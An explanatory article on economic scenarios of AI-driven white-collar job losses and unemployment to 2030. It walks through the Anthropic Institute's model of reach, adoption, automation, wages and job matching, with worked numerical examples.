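# Modelling white-collar job losses from fast AI progress to 2030

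## What a scenario of AI job losses calculates

White-collar jobs are those in management, the professions, sales and office work, and about 62 percent of employed Americans hold one. Economists also call them cognitive occupations or knowledge work. Since 2025, AI companies, governments, investors and academics have published estimates of how many of these jobs would disappear if AI kept improving quickly up to 2030, and how this would affect unemployment.

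Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought the question to public attention in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. The rate in November 2026 was 4.0 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained...*, traces how Amodei's position has changed since the interview. In January 2026 Amodei described AI as a general substitute for human labour, and in May he suggested that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people shift to the remaining 10 percent and get far more done. By June he was more pessimistic again, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of "a decent possibility" that AI causes significant and enduring job loss whatever anyone does to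 prevent it.

Rough arithmetic shows that the entry-level job losses in the 2025 warning would lead to the unemployment it describes only under strong further assumptions. Raising unemployment from 4 to 10 percent means that another 6 of every 100 people in the labour force are out of work and looking for it. About 60 of the 100 are white-collar workers. If one white-collar job in five is entry-level, that is 12 jobs, and losing half of them gives the 6, provided that nobody who loses such a job finds another. Reaching 20 percent the same way would require more than half of all white-collar jobs to be entry-level. Otherwise, the losses would have to spread to more senior staff or to other kinds of work.

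### Scenarios and forecasts

Someone who writes a scenario works out what would follow from a set of assumptions, without saying how likely those assumptions are. A forecaster states what they expect to happen, ideally with a probability, and later events can prove them wrong. The most detailed scenarios of AI and jobs come from the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Amodei's own company. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) states that its scenarios "are not predictions" and attaches no probabilities to them.

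One person can make a mild forecast and publish an alarming scenario without contradicting himself. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, at least not because of AI. That September he co-authored the Anthropic Institute's paper, and in the most extreme of its three scenarios unemployment is close to 12 percent in 2030. In July he was forecasting conditions in mid-2027, while the paper's scenarios show what would happen by 2030 if AI improved and spread at the pace assumed in each.

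Economists have turned to scenarios mainly because they disagree widely about the inputs. Anton Korinek, the paper's lead author, gave this reason in an earlier article, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He and Donghyun Suh had compared a business-as-usual path with paths on which transformative AI arrives in five or twenty years, because the course of the technology was too uncertain for a single projection. Scenarios are also used for planning. McCrory told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the scenarios "are not predetermined" and that people have some say in which one comes about. Anthropic has begun to plan this way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy page with the same title as Amodei's essay, the company proposes expanded unemployment insurance as the priority "in the 10% scenario" and argues that unprecedented unemployment would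 call for more than temporary support.

A scenario can also start from an outcome and work back to the conditions it requires. In June 2026, writers at FARSIGHT, the magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, took Amodei's warning at face value and asked what would have to be true by 2030. Their story follows a French insurer that froze hiring in 2026 and let its staff shrink. They concluded that the scenario works only if the government acts quickly and coherently, citizens do not revolt, and the labour market absorbs the shock gradually.

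Amodei's sentence falls between the two kinds of statement. It has a number and a date, as a forecast would, but he said "could" and gave neither a probability nor the steps leading to that outcome. He has since explained that he issues such warnings so that policymakers and companies have time to adapt. That is a reasonable purpose for a warning, but other people still have to work out the steps.

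### From what AI can do to who is out of work

Most economists who have tried to model AI's effect on jobs use a task-based model. They treat the economy as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and a job as a bundle of tasks. Either a worker or capital (machines, software, computing power) performs each task, whichever is cheaper. Automation means that capital becomes the cheaper option for a task that people used to do. A job can lose several tasks this way and still exist. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to a technical paper, uses the example of a nurse. AI may chart her patients' vital signs and order supplies by itself, and it may help her draft discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe a patient. It may also bring her new work, such as checking how well an AI system triages incoming patients.

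To get from tasks to a number of unemployed people, a modeller needs a series of quantities. The first is reach, the share of all paid work that AI can affect. AI displaces workers only if firms use it, so the next is the adoption share, the fraction of the work within reach that people do with AI. Korinek and colleagues count individual performances of a task, because a law firm may review some contracts with AI and others by hand. Then the modeller needs the automation share, the fraction of the work done with AI that AI does by itself rather than by assisting a worker.

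These three numbers are multiplied together, so published estimates can differ widely. If one modeller's figure for each is twice another's, the first modeller's estimate of how much work AI takes over will be eight times as high.

The next quantity is the productivity gain, or how much cheaper the work becomes. A larger gain means fewer hours for the same output, but customers may also buy more once the price falls. The strong version of this effect is the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource more efficient raises the total use of it. Amodei's remark about the remaining 10 percent of a job is an argument of this kind. The modeller then needs a new-task ratio, which is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each one AI takes over. Last, the modeller has to say where displaced people go, how many openings they find there and how long the move takes, since changing occupation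 can require retraining.

### Exposure, job loss, unemployment and participation

Public argument about AI and work tends to run together four measures that belong to different points on this chain.

A job is exposed if AI could affect a meaningful part of its tasks, even if AI only makes the worker faster. Employment in highly exposed jobs can still grow. FARSIGHT, citing US data published in *The Economist*, reported that the number of software developers rose by about 7 percent, radiologists by 10 percent and paralegals by 21 percent over three years in which AI tools for all three jobs improved a great deal.

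Job loss is a fall in the number of positions. It can happen without dismissals if employers leave vacancies unfilled, and a loss in one occupation may come with a gain in another. A headline about jobs lost may give either the number of positions that disappeared or that number minus the new ones, and the two can differ greatly.

The US unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people as a share of the labour force, which is the employed plus the unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* defines both groups. Anyone who did any work for pay during the survey week is employed, so an accountant who lost her job and drove a delivery van for one afternoon that week counts as employed. People are unemployed if they have no job, are available for work, and either actively looked for a job in the previous four weeks or are waiting for recall from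 a layoff. Attending a training course does not count as looking.

Adults who neither have a job nor are looking for one are outside the labour force, including those who want a job but have given up searching because they believe there is none for them. The participation rate is the share of adults in the labour force. When people leave the labour force, the unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding work, and something like this happened in November 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the number of jobs fell by 6,000 while the unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people. It had shrunk by a million over the year. Participation slipped to 61.8 percent, according to *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.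 The report also quoted the economist Dean Baker's point that, with almost no net immigration, the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

In the Anthropic Institute's model, AI does not change the size of the labour force, so every displaced white-collar worker counts as unemployed until someone hires them. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that in the past much of the adjustment between occupations happened through people entering and leaving the labour force. If many displaced workers retired early or went back to college, the same job losses would produce a lower unemployment rate than the model does.

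### An office of 100 workers

An invented example shows how much depends on the later links in the chain. Suppose the whole labour force of a small town is 100 people, all employed reviewing contracts in one office. AI can do half of the work, and the office uses it to fully automate two fifths of that half, or 20 percent of the total. Now 80 people can produce what 100 did. The amount of automation is the same in every row below.

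| What happens next | Jobs in the office | People looking for work | Labour force | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients order 25 percent more work | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 20 people leave and all find other jobs in town | 80 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 20 leave; 10 find other jobs, 10 are still looking | 80 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 20 leave; 10 are still looking, 10 have stopped | 80 | 10 | 90 | 11% |
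| 20 leave and all are still looking | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 20 leave and all have stopped looking | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0% |

Everyone in the office is exposed to AI in all six rows. Unemployment ranges from zero to 20 percent, and it is zero in both the best outcome for the workers and what may be the worst.

The row with no job losses is more plausible than it looks. If the AI costs almost nothing and the office passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 20 percent. Clients who buy 25 percent more at that price spend the same total as before (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). So the office keeps all its staff if clients keep spending the same amount on contract review, and it shrinks if they spend less. If the AI had only assisted the workers on that fifth of the work, halving the time it takes, it would have freed 10 people's time instead of 20.

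The number of dismissals also depends on how fast the office automates. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in normal times about 0.63 percent of white-collar workers leave their jobs for unemployment each month. At that rate roughly 20 of the 100 would leave over three years anyway, so the office could make the change over that time without dismissing anyone. If it made the change in three months, only about 2 would have left and it would have to dismiss 18. The slower change still hurts the people the office would otherwise have hired, most of them young. This is one reason the debate focuses so much on entry-level jobs. McCrory sees no material effect of AI on US unemployment so far, but does find that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles has weakened.

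Pay can also fall. At current salaries the office wants 80 people, but at some lower salary it would keep all 100, perhaps by taking on low-value contracts it now turns away. The market-clearing wage is the one at which the number of people who want the jobs equals the number employers want to hire. If pay dropped to that level at once, there would be no unemployment, but all 100 people would earn less. In practice employers reset base pay about once a year and seldom cut it, so a fall in demand for workers tends to cause job losses first. Any unemployment figure for 2030 therefore depends heavily on how quickly pay adjusts.

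The office's income is split between its staff and its owners, and economists call the part that goes to wages the labour share. For the US economy, Korinek and colleagues use the conventional figure of 60 percent, although Axios reported a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026, and the number depends on which incomes a statistician includes. Suppose the office takes in $10 million a year and pays out $6 million of it in equal salaries. If it drops 20 of its 100 people and keeps its fees unchanged, wages fall to $4.8 million and the labour share to 48 percent. A falling share does not by itself make workers poorer. If an economy grew by half while its labour share fell from 60 to 45 percent, total wages would still be an eighth higher, though that total does not show which workers received them.

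### The main cases

Published work on fast AI progress differs in how many of the steps from AI's reach to an unemployment rate it covers. The Anthropic Institute's model covers all of them, with public equations, under modest, substantial and extreme assumptions. Citrini, an investment research firm, and the UK government wrote narrative scenarios, so readers have to find the assumptions in the story. OpenAI and the consultancy BCG counted jobs at risk occupation by occupation, which is closer to measuring exposure than unemployment. Academic economists and forecasters have estimated productivity, growth and employment, and some of them say what they expect to happen.

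## Anthropic's model: from AI assumptions to fewer office jobs

Korinek, Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, published the model in September 2026 with Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. Anthropic sells the technology they are modelling. Its Claude models already do some of the office work that AI takes over in the scenarios, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, leads the institute that issued the paper, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

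This interest could push the numbers either way, since large effects make the product look powerful and small ones make it look harmless. Readers have some protection because the paper includes every equation and value, so anyone can rerun the model with different values. Outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo, whose research the model builds on, also commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. The interest matters most for the inputs, since some values are based on records of how people use Claude.

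### Tasks, instances and two groups of jobs

The economy in the model makes one product, GDP, from a very large number of task instances. A task instance is a task done once, such as one contract review. Each instance goes to labour or capital, whichever costs less. The cost of labour is the wage divided by how much the worker gets done, and the cost of capital is the rental price divided by how much the equipment gets done. The rental price is what a firm pays to use equipment for a year. In the economy without AI, it is 11.5 percent of the equipment's value, made up of a 6.5 percent return for the owner and 5 percent for wear. The model has only one kind of capital, which includes computing power, buildings and trucks.

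They then set the task substitution elasticity (σ), which measures how strongly buyers respond when some work becomes cheaper, at 0.5. If contract reviews become 10 percent cheaper relative to everything else, buyers purchase about 5 percent more of them and so spend less on them in total. Cheap contract review is of limited use unless the rest of a deal gets done too, so work that AI has not touched becomes a bottleneck and takes a growing share of spending. The evidence for 0.5 is thin. Acemoglu and Restrepo used the value in a 2022 paper, and it goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other published estimates lie above 1.

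The same 0.5 applies to two instances of one task. In the model, a contract review by AI and one by a lawyer are therefore no closer substitutes than a contract review and a roof repair. Many clients would see the two reviews as closer substitutes than that. If they regarded them as nearly equivalent, the cheaper review would draw business away from the lawyer, and the model probably understates that loss.

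The model divides all workers into two groups and lets AI affect only one of them. The cognitive group holds 62.4 percent of US employment and covers twelve of the government's 22 major categories of civilian occupation. The other ten include construction, transport, cleaning, food service and factory work. Oddly, cashiers count as cognitive workers because they belong to the sales category, and registered nurses do because they belong to the healthcare practitioners category. Anthropic's plain-language page names nursing and electrical work as jobs a displaced coder might move to, but in the model a coder who became a registered nurse would stay in the cognitive group.

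In the model, all workers within a group are identical and earn the same wage. It does not distinguish a law firm's senior partner from its newest graduate, so the paper has no figure for the entry-level jobs in Amodei's warning. Reviewers of the draft similarly complained that a model that does not follow individual workers gives only a coarse picture of what workers lose when they are displaced.

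### The five inputs

A scenario consists mainly of values for five inputs: reach (m), the adoption share (d), the productivity gain (a), the automation share (ψ) and the new-task ratio (ρ). Reach is weighted by pay, and the productivity gain is the fall in the log cost of an instance.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (m) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
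| Adoption share (d) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Productivity gain (a) | 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share (ψ) | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New-task ratio (ρ) | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *All work done with AI (m × d)* | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| *Cognitive work done with AI* | 2% | 6% | 19% | 48% |

The two rows in italics are calculated from reach and adoption. Gains of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 make the work 26, 36 and 55 percent cheaper. The gain already differs across the scenarios in mid-2026, so they reflect somewhat different views of the present as well as the future.

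The equations always multiply reach by adoption, so an AI that could do 60 percent of all work but was used for a fifth of that work would have the same effect as one that could do 30 percent and was used for two fifths. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, *A new Anthropic model seeks to test...* (2026), Korinek said that an AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

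Both inputs follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off towards a ceiling. For reach the curve is

m(t) = 0.624 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t*)))

where t* is the date at which reach passes half its ceiling and κ sets the steepness. The ceiling of 0.624 is all cognitive work, and for adoption it is 1. The authors fix the value in mid-2026 and the value at the start of 2030, and the curve between them follows. For reach, κ is 0.14 in the modest scenario, 0.33 in the substantial one and 0.75 in the extreme one. The gain rises in a straight line, while the automation share and the new-task ratio stay constant throughout.

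Most of the change in these curves comes late. Between mid-2026 and 2030, the share of all work done with AI doubles about every 28 months in the modest scenario, every 13 or 14 months in the substantial one and every nine or ten months in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does about 7 percent of all work at the start of 2028 and 30 percent two years later. The scenarios would be hard to tell apart in 2027 economic data.

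The starting values are somewhat questionable. Reach in 2026 comes from a measure that McCrory built with an Anthropic colleague, Maxim Massenkoff. They scored each occupation by the share of its working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude, counting assistance as half and little-used tasks as zero. The average was 0.22 for cognitive occupations and 0.01 for the others, which gives 0.14 overall. The 2030 values come instead from ratings, first circulated in 2023, of which tasks language models could feasibly affect. The value of 0.2 comes from the low end of those ratings, 0.3 from the middle and 0.5 from near the high end.

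Part of the rise in reach between 2026 and 2030 therefore comes from a change in how it is measured, from tasks where people use AI to tasks where raters thought they could. By the second measure, reach may already have been well above 0.14. The change in measure matters little for the 2030 results, which depend on the 2030 values. It matters more for the authors' hope that incoming data will show which scenario the economy is in, because anyone tracking reach would have to choose between the two measures.

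For adoption, the model starts from a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. It uses a lower value, 0.10, because firms that use AI do so for only a few tasks, and only some instances of each. The automation share ranges from roughly what Anthropic sees in chat use today to a scenario in which most people hand whole jobs to AI agents. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

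### How much more the economy produces

Economists measure the overall effect of a technology by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A long-standing result, Hulten's theorem, gives a simple rule for it. If one part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, overall productivity rises by the cost saving multiplied by that part's share of all spending. Applied to AI, this gives

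productivity rise ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The formula multiplies by 0.6, the labour share, because reach is a fraction of wages and wages are 60 percent of income. In the substantial scenario, the result is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent by 2030. The modest scenario gives 0.7 percent and the extreme one about 14 percent. The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the changes get larger. The exact solutions are slightly lower, at 2.9 percent in the substantial scenario.

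The automation share does not appear in the formula. If AI makes a contract review 36 percent cheaper, the economy saves the same amount whether AI does the review alone or helps a lawyer do it faster. The automation share determines who receives the saving and who has to find other work.

GDP rises by more than productivity because firms add the equipment that automated work needs. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent above the no-AI path by 2030. This extra capital adds about five percentage points to the GDP gain and productivity adds three, leaving GDP 8.3 percent higher. GDP is 1.6 percent higher in the modest scenario and 32.4 percent higher in the extreme one, where the economy grows by more than 15 percent in the final year.

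In the model, AI also raises output by speeding up research, but the effect by 2030 is very small. Research receives a share of GDP that does not depend on AI, so when AI makes the economy a third larger, as in the extreme scenario, the research budget is a third larger too. Without AI, the stock of ideas grows by 1.67 percent a year. A budget a third larger for a whole year would raise that to about 2.2 percent and leave the stock only half a percent higher at the end of the year. But GDP is a third larger only at the very end of the period. Each new idea also makes the next one harder to find, a pattern calibrated from research published in 2020. By 2030 the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is 0.6 percent above the no-AI path. If the extra research continued, the stock would eventually be about 10 percent above that path, but this would take decades.

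This result concerns research in general and leaves out the feedback that worries people most, in which AI improves itself. New ideas in the model make workers more productive at everything, but they do not make AI better or automate anything. The authors explain that the productivity gain they chose already includes any gains from AI improving itself, and Anthropic's plain-language page says the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement. The model therefore assumes the effects of the most consequential research instead of calculating them. More than one reviewer argued that the authors may be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress, and the authors themselves describe their innovation effects as "likely a lower bound".

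### How many people leave office work

The authors calculate the loss of cognitive jobs by looking first at everybody else. AI does not change how electricians or cleaners work, so demand for them depends on only two things, how much the economy produces and what they cost:

change in other jobs = change in output per worker − σ × change in the wage

Changes are in logarithms, relative to the no-AI path. In the substantial scenario, if everyone had a job, output per worker would be about 9 percent higher and the wage about 2 percent higher. Demand for workers outside cognitive occupations would rise by the output gain minus half the wage rise, or about 8 percent. The labour force is the same size with or without AI, so the extra workers have to come from cognitive occupations. Because the cognitive group is larger to begin with, its proportional loss is about 0.6 times the other group's gain.

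Written in terms of the five inputs, the change in other jobs has two parts:

change in other jobs ≈ (1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + (1 − σ) × (1 − ψ) × m × d × a

The term before the plus sign is net displacement, the work AI takes over minus the new work it creates for people. The term after it is the labour released by assistance. With σ at 0.5, lower prices raise demand enough to absorb about half of the hours AI saves. If σ were 1, customers would spend the same total as before and assistance would release no workers.

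If people did 100 units of work before AI, then in the substantial scenario AI is used for 12 of them, doing nine on its own and assisting with three. The nine automated units create 2.25 units of new work for people, so the net loss is 6.75. The three assisted units now need only as much labour as 2.4 did before, which frees another 0.6. People are left with about 92.6 units.

The other occupations keep their original 37.6 units. Those units now make up 40.6 percent of the work people do, and in the long run the same percentage of workers will do them. The cognitive group's share falls from 62.4 to 59.4 percent. The paper's exact formula gives the same answer, and the table applies it to all three scenarios.

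| Out of 100 units of work, or 100 employed people | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net displacement | 1.0 | 6.75 | 27.0 |
| Labour released by assistance | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Work left for people | 98.7 | 92.6 | 72.0 |
| People in cognitive jobs (62.4 without AI) | 61.9 | 59.4 | 47.8 |
| Fall in cognitive jobs | 0.8% | 4.8% | 23.4% |

Employment moves towards these levels. The falls that Korinek and colleagues report for 2030 are slightly smaller, at 0.5, 3.9 and 21.5 percent, because they are measured from mid-2026, when a little of the shift has already happened, and because some of the people due to move will not have done so by 2030.

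Assistance has little effect on the outcome except in the modest scenario. In the other two, more than nine tenths of the shift comes from net displacement, which does not depend on the size of the productivity gain. AI displaces a worker whether it does her task for 1 percent less or for half the price.

In this calculation, everyone who leaves cognitive work ends up in another job, and unemployment arises only because the move takes time. In the extreme scenario, other occupations would need to employ 39 percent more people than they otherwise would. Anthropic's reasoning is that people in a richer economy want more of everything that AI cannot do. Its page gives the example of faster design and permitting, which would let more construction projects go ahead. It is plausible that demand would rise in this way, but the model does not account for whether building sites, care homes and kitchens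 could take on so many people within a few years, apart from limiting how quickly they advertise vacancies.

The model's assumptions also fix the direction of the result. The authors restrict the new-task ratio to values between 0 and 1 and set σ below 1, so neither part of the formula can be negative and no combination of the five inputs makes cognitive employment grow. Some reviewers questioned this and asked whether occupations exposed to AI might expand. There is some evidence that they might, since the number of US software developers rose over the three years in which coding tools improved most. For AI to increase office employment in the model, customers would have to respond much more strongly to lower prices, or AI would have to create more tasks for people than it takes away.

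### Evidence on new tasks

The number of tasks AI creates for people is the least measured of the five inputs. The 0.5 in the modest scenario comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo, who studied demand for labour in the United States from 1947 to 2017 and call the arrival of new tasks for people reinstatement. The internet, for example, lowered demand for corporate librarians but created jobs for web designers and search engine optimisers. According to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), a summary of their paper, reinstatement was as large as displacement between 1947 and 1987, and total pay per head grew by 2.5 percent a year. From 1987 to 2017 displacement was larger and reinstatement much smaller, and pay growth fell to 1.33 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues read the later period as roughly one new task for every two automated.

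Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated this ratio from wages and labour's share of value in different sectors, not by counting tasks. It also covers three decades, which gave people time to train and firms time to discover what the new work was. In Anthropic's model, new tasks appear as soon as AI automates the old ones, and people start doing them immediately. The ratio could be 0.5 over thirty years but much lower over the first four.

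The ratios of 0.25 and 0 have no historical source. The case for a ratio near zero is that earlier machines could not learn a new job, while an AI able to do most office tasks might learn one before any person had trained for it. But no technology on record has brought the ratio that low, even in the recent decades when reinstatement was weak.

Newer research adds more about the nature of new work than about the ratio itself. The Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026) reports that between 2011 and 2023, 18 percent of US workers held jobs introduced since 1970. The underlying paper of the same name (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) traces the emergence of new work to surges in demand at particular places and times. It also finds that new work pays more than additional jobs in existing occupations because it calls for expertise that few people have yet. If that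 pay premium holds for AI, the model sets pay for new tasks too low, since it gives them the same cost as the work that people already do. But calculating the ratio from a count of new jobs also requires a count of the jobs that automation removed over the same years.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) proposes measuring AI's effect on work by dividing the paid hours in new activities by the paid hours displaced by automation, both counted from the same starting year. Displaced hours are hard to measure because they depend on an estimate of the work people would otherwise have done. A comparable calculation on past job titles gives 1.09, meaning that labour in new titles roughly matched relative losses elsewhere. That figure is above the highest value that Anthropic's model allows, but it is a historical accounting comparison, and the paper warns against treating it as an estimate for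 AI.

There is almost no direct evidence on AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, compared occupations and countries with more and less generative AI to see whether workers reported that technology had removed tasks from their jobs or added new ones. It found no detectable average effect on either. One explanation is that firms have so far fitted AI into existing ways of working. Without measurable displacement, the ratio can't be calculated, and the result is as consistent with 0 as with 0.5. Autor says in MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* that it is too soon to tell how AI will affect the workplace.

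### Why wages can fall in a richer economy

The productivity gain has to go to someone. In the model it goes either to workers, through the wage, or to the owners of capital, through the rental price:

0.6 × rise in the wage + 0.4 × rise in the rental price ≈ productivity rise

The weights are the shares of income that labour and capital receive before AI. In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by 2.9 percent. If the rental price of capital stayed the same, the whole gain would go to workers and the average wage would rise by about 5 percent. But the rental price rises by 4.6 percent, which takes up 1.8 of the 2.9 points, so the wage rises by only 1.9 percent. If the rental price rose by more than about 7 percent, it would take up the entire gain and the average wage would fall below what it would have been without AI.

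The rental price rises because automation suddenly increases demand for equipment. When AI takes over a task, the firm's spending on it shifts from wages to capital, even if the saving is tiny. If many firms do this at once and new equipment arrives slowly, they bid up its price for everyone, including the builder hiring an excavator. Workers then have fewer tasks and more expensive tools. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so" because they can replace people but don't make the economy much richer. For a given amount of automation, mediocre AI is therefore worse for wages than excellent AI.

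The capital supply elasticity (ε) measures how readily the economy adds equipment when its rental price rises. The model sets it at 3, so a 1 percent rise in the rental price brings 3 percent more capital. This is half a published long-run estimate, because five years is too short for full adjustment. It is still higher than past saving rates would imply over that time. The paper's justification is that AI runs mostly on computing equipment, which firms finance on world markets and build within a year or two. With an elasticity of 1, the average wage in the substantial scenario ends up 1.6 percent below its no-AI path instead of 2.1 percent above it. The number of people who have to leave cognitive work is the same either way, because the formula for it does not include the rental price.

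Even at 3, workers as a whole gain little. Labour's share of income falls to 59.4 percent in the modest scenario, 56.1 percent in the substantial one and 45.2 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, GDP is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher, so nearly all of the additional income goes to the owners of capital.

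## Anthropic's model: from unemployed workers to an unemployment rate

The falls in cognitive employment calculated so far describe the economy after everyone has moved to new work. Korinek and colleagues get unemployment from this shift by adding two delays. Cognitive pay falls too slowly for firms to keep all their staff, and people who lose their jobs take time to find new ones, especially in a different kind of work.

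### Why lower pay saves few jobs

Most firms would keep surplus staff if the wage were low enough. In this model it would have to be very low, because the task substitution elasticity of 0.5 also determines how firms respond to wages. If cognitive pay falls by 10 percent and the size of the economy stays the same, firms employ only about 5 percent more cognitive workers. When pay adjusts at once in the extreme scenario, the cognitive wage ends up 42 percent below its no-AI path.

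Cuts of that size within four years are hard to imagine, so in the main scenarios pay moves gradually:

this month's relative wage = 0.944 × last month's relative wage + 0.056 × market-clearing relative wage

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of cognitive pay to the wage everyone would earn if people could move freely between occupations. The 0.944 comes from the wage stickiness (ξ), which is set at 0.5 a year. If the market-clearing wage stayed constant, half of the gap between it and actual pay would remain after twelve months. But the market-clearing wage keeps falling as AI spreads, and actual pay lags behind. While pay is above the market-clearing level, firms want fewer cognitive workers than there are, and the rest are unemployed.

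The market-clearing wage depends on the size of the cognitive group, which consists of people in cognitive jobs plus the extra unemployed who came from them. When someone leaves the group by finding work as an electrician, for example, this slightly reduces the downward pressure on pay for those who remain.

### One month in the model

At the start of each month, firms compare the cognitive workers they have with the number they want at the current wage. Suppose they have 1,000 and want 988. In normal times about six of the 1,000 would leave for unemployment during the month anyway. Firms do not replace them, and they lay off the other six:

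layoffs = surplus staff − ordinary departures (or zero, if departures cover the surplus)

Korinek and colleagues call the ordinary departures "quits", but the rate also covers dismissals unrelated to AI, because they set it from the number of people who move from a job into unemployment in a normal month. A little over half of the rate rises and falls with job prospects, because people hold on to their jobs when new ones are scarce. If the chance of finding a job halved, only four or five of the 1,000 would leave, and firms would have to lay off seven or eight.

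Under this rule, the scenarios differ in whether firms need layoffs, as well as in how far demand for workers falls. By the paper's formulas, the number of cognitive workers that firms want falls by a little under 2 percent over all of 2029 in the substantial scenario, or between one and two people per 1,000 each month. Ordinary departures easily cover that, so firms should need to lay off almost nobody. Unemployment still rises, because firms fill fewer of the vacancies left by departures and people who are out of work search for longer. In the extreme scenario, the number of workers firms want falls by more than 1 percent a month in 2029. Departures can't cover that, so firms start laying people off.

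Meanwhile, employers in the other occupations advertise jobs to replace the people who leave, about 14 in every 1,000 each month in normal times, and to close part of the gap between the staff they have and the staff they want. They expect to fill 65 percent of openings within the month, so they post about three for every two people they hope to hire.

In the model, cognitive employers post openings only for departures they want to replace. They don't want to replace anyone in a month when they are laying people off, so the model has no white-collar hiring that month. This is because the model treats all cognitive employers as one. In reality, some firms hire accountants while others lay them off, even in a bad recession, and a laid-off accountant's best chance of finding work is usually another accounting job. The model therefore probably exaggerates unemployment in the extreme scenario.

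Searchers and openings then meet through a matching function, a formula economists use for how many hires result from a given number of each:

hires = 0.76 × S × v / (S^1.27 + v^1.27)^(1/1.27)

Here S is the search effort directed at a group of occupations and v is the number of openings in it. Doubling both doubles hires. If searchers far outnumber openings, one more searcher adds almost no hires. Hires cannot exceed 76 percent of the search effort or of the openings, whichever is smaller. The 0.76 is calibrated so that, on average, employers fill 65 percent of openings within the month, in line with job-openings data for 2010–19.

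An unemployed person searches in both groups, but effort outside their old group counts for less. With these numbers, an unemployed cognitive worker in normal times has about an 18 percent chance each month of finding another cognitive job and a 3 or 4 percent chance of finding a job elsewhere. At the end of each month, the people hired leave the pool of unemployed and the people who quit or lost their jobs enter it.

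### How hard it is to change occupation

The switching discount (μ) measures how much unemployed workers' job search outside their old occupation group counts. The estimate comes from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Between 2010 and 2019, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it in another occupation group, and 11 percent of job-finders from the other occupations moved into cognitive work. These figures exclude apparent switches caused by coding errors.

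The two percentages differ partly because the two groups hire at different rates. To separate hiring rates from the difficulty of switching, write h for the hiring rate in the other occupations divided by the rate in cognitive ones. The odds of landing outside the old group are then

19/81 = μ × h for cognitive workers, and 11/89 = μ / h for everyone else.

Multiplying the two equations removes h and leaves μ² = 0.029, so μ is 0.17. An hour of searching outside the old group is about as effective as ten minutes of searching inside it.

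The estimate reflects both workers' abilities and their preferences. A lawyer who never applies for roofing work lowers it as much as one who applies and is turned down. If roofers' pay rose by a third relative to everyone else's, more lawyers might apply, but the model keeps the discount fixed regardless of the pay gap.

The modest scenario uses 0.17, which Korinek and colleagues lower to 0.08 in the substantial scenario and 0.04 in the extreme one. They point out that the average combines cognitive workers who differ widely. Among unemployed sales and office workers who find a job, 28 percent find it outside cognitive work, compared with 10 percent of managers and professionals. An estimate for managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09. Korinek and colleagues also argue that switching gets harder when a large part of an occupation group searches at once for jobs that other employers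 have not yet created.

The evidence on managers and professionals supports a value near 0.08 if AI mainly displaces them. If it mostly replaces clerks and call-centre staff, the right value could be above 0.17. The crowding argument is weaker, because the matching function already lowers everyone's chances when many people compete for few openings, and a separate input already delays the openings. The low values also apply from 2024, before there was any crowding, and 0.04 is not based on data.

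The discount limits how fast people can move even when jobs are plentiful. Hires per unit of search effort cannot exceed 0.76 a month, so a displaced cognitive worker's monthly chance of finding a job elsewhere cannot exceed 0.76 times the discount.

| Delays in the model | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching discount (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Highest possible monthly chance of a job outside cognitive work | 13% | 6% | 3% |
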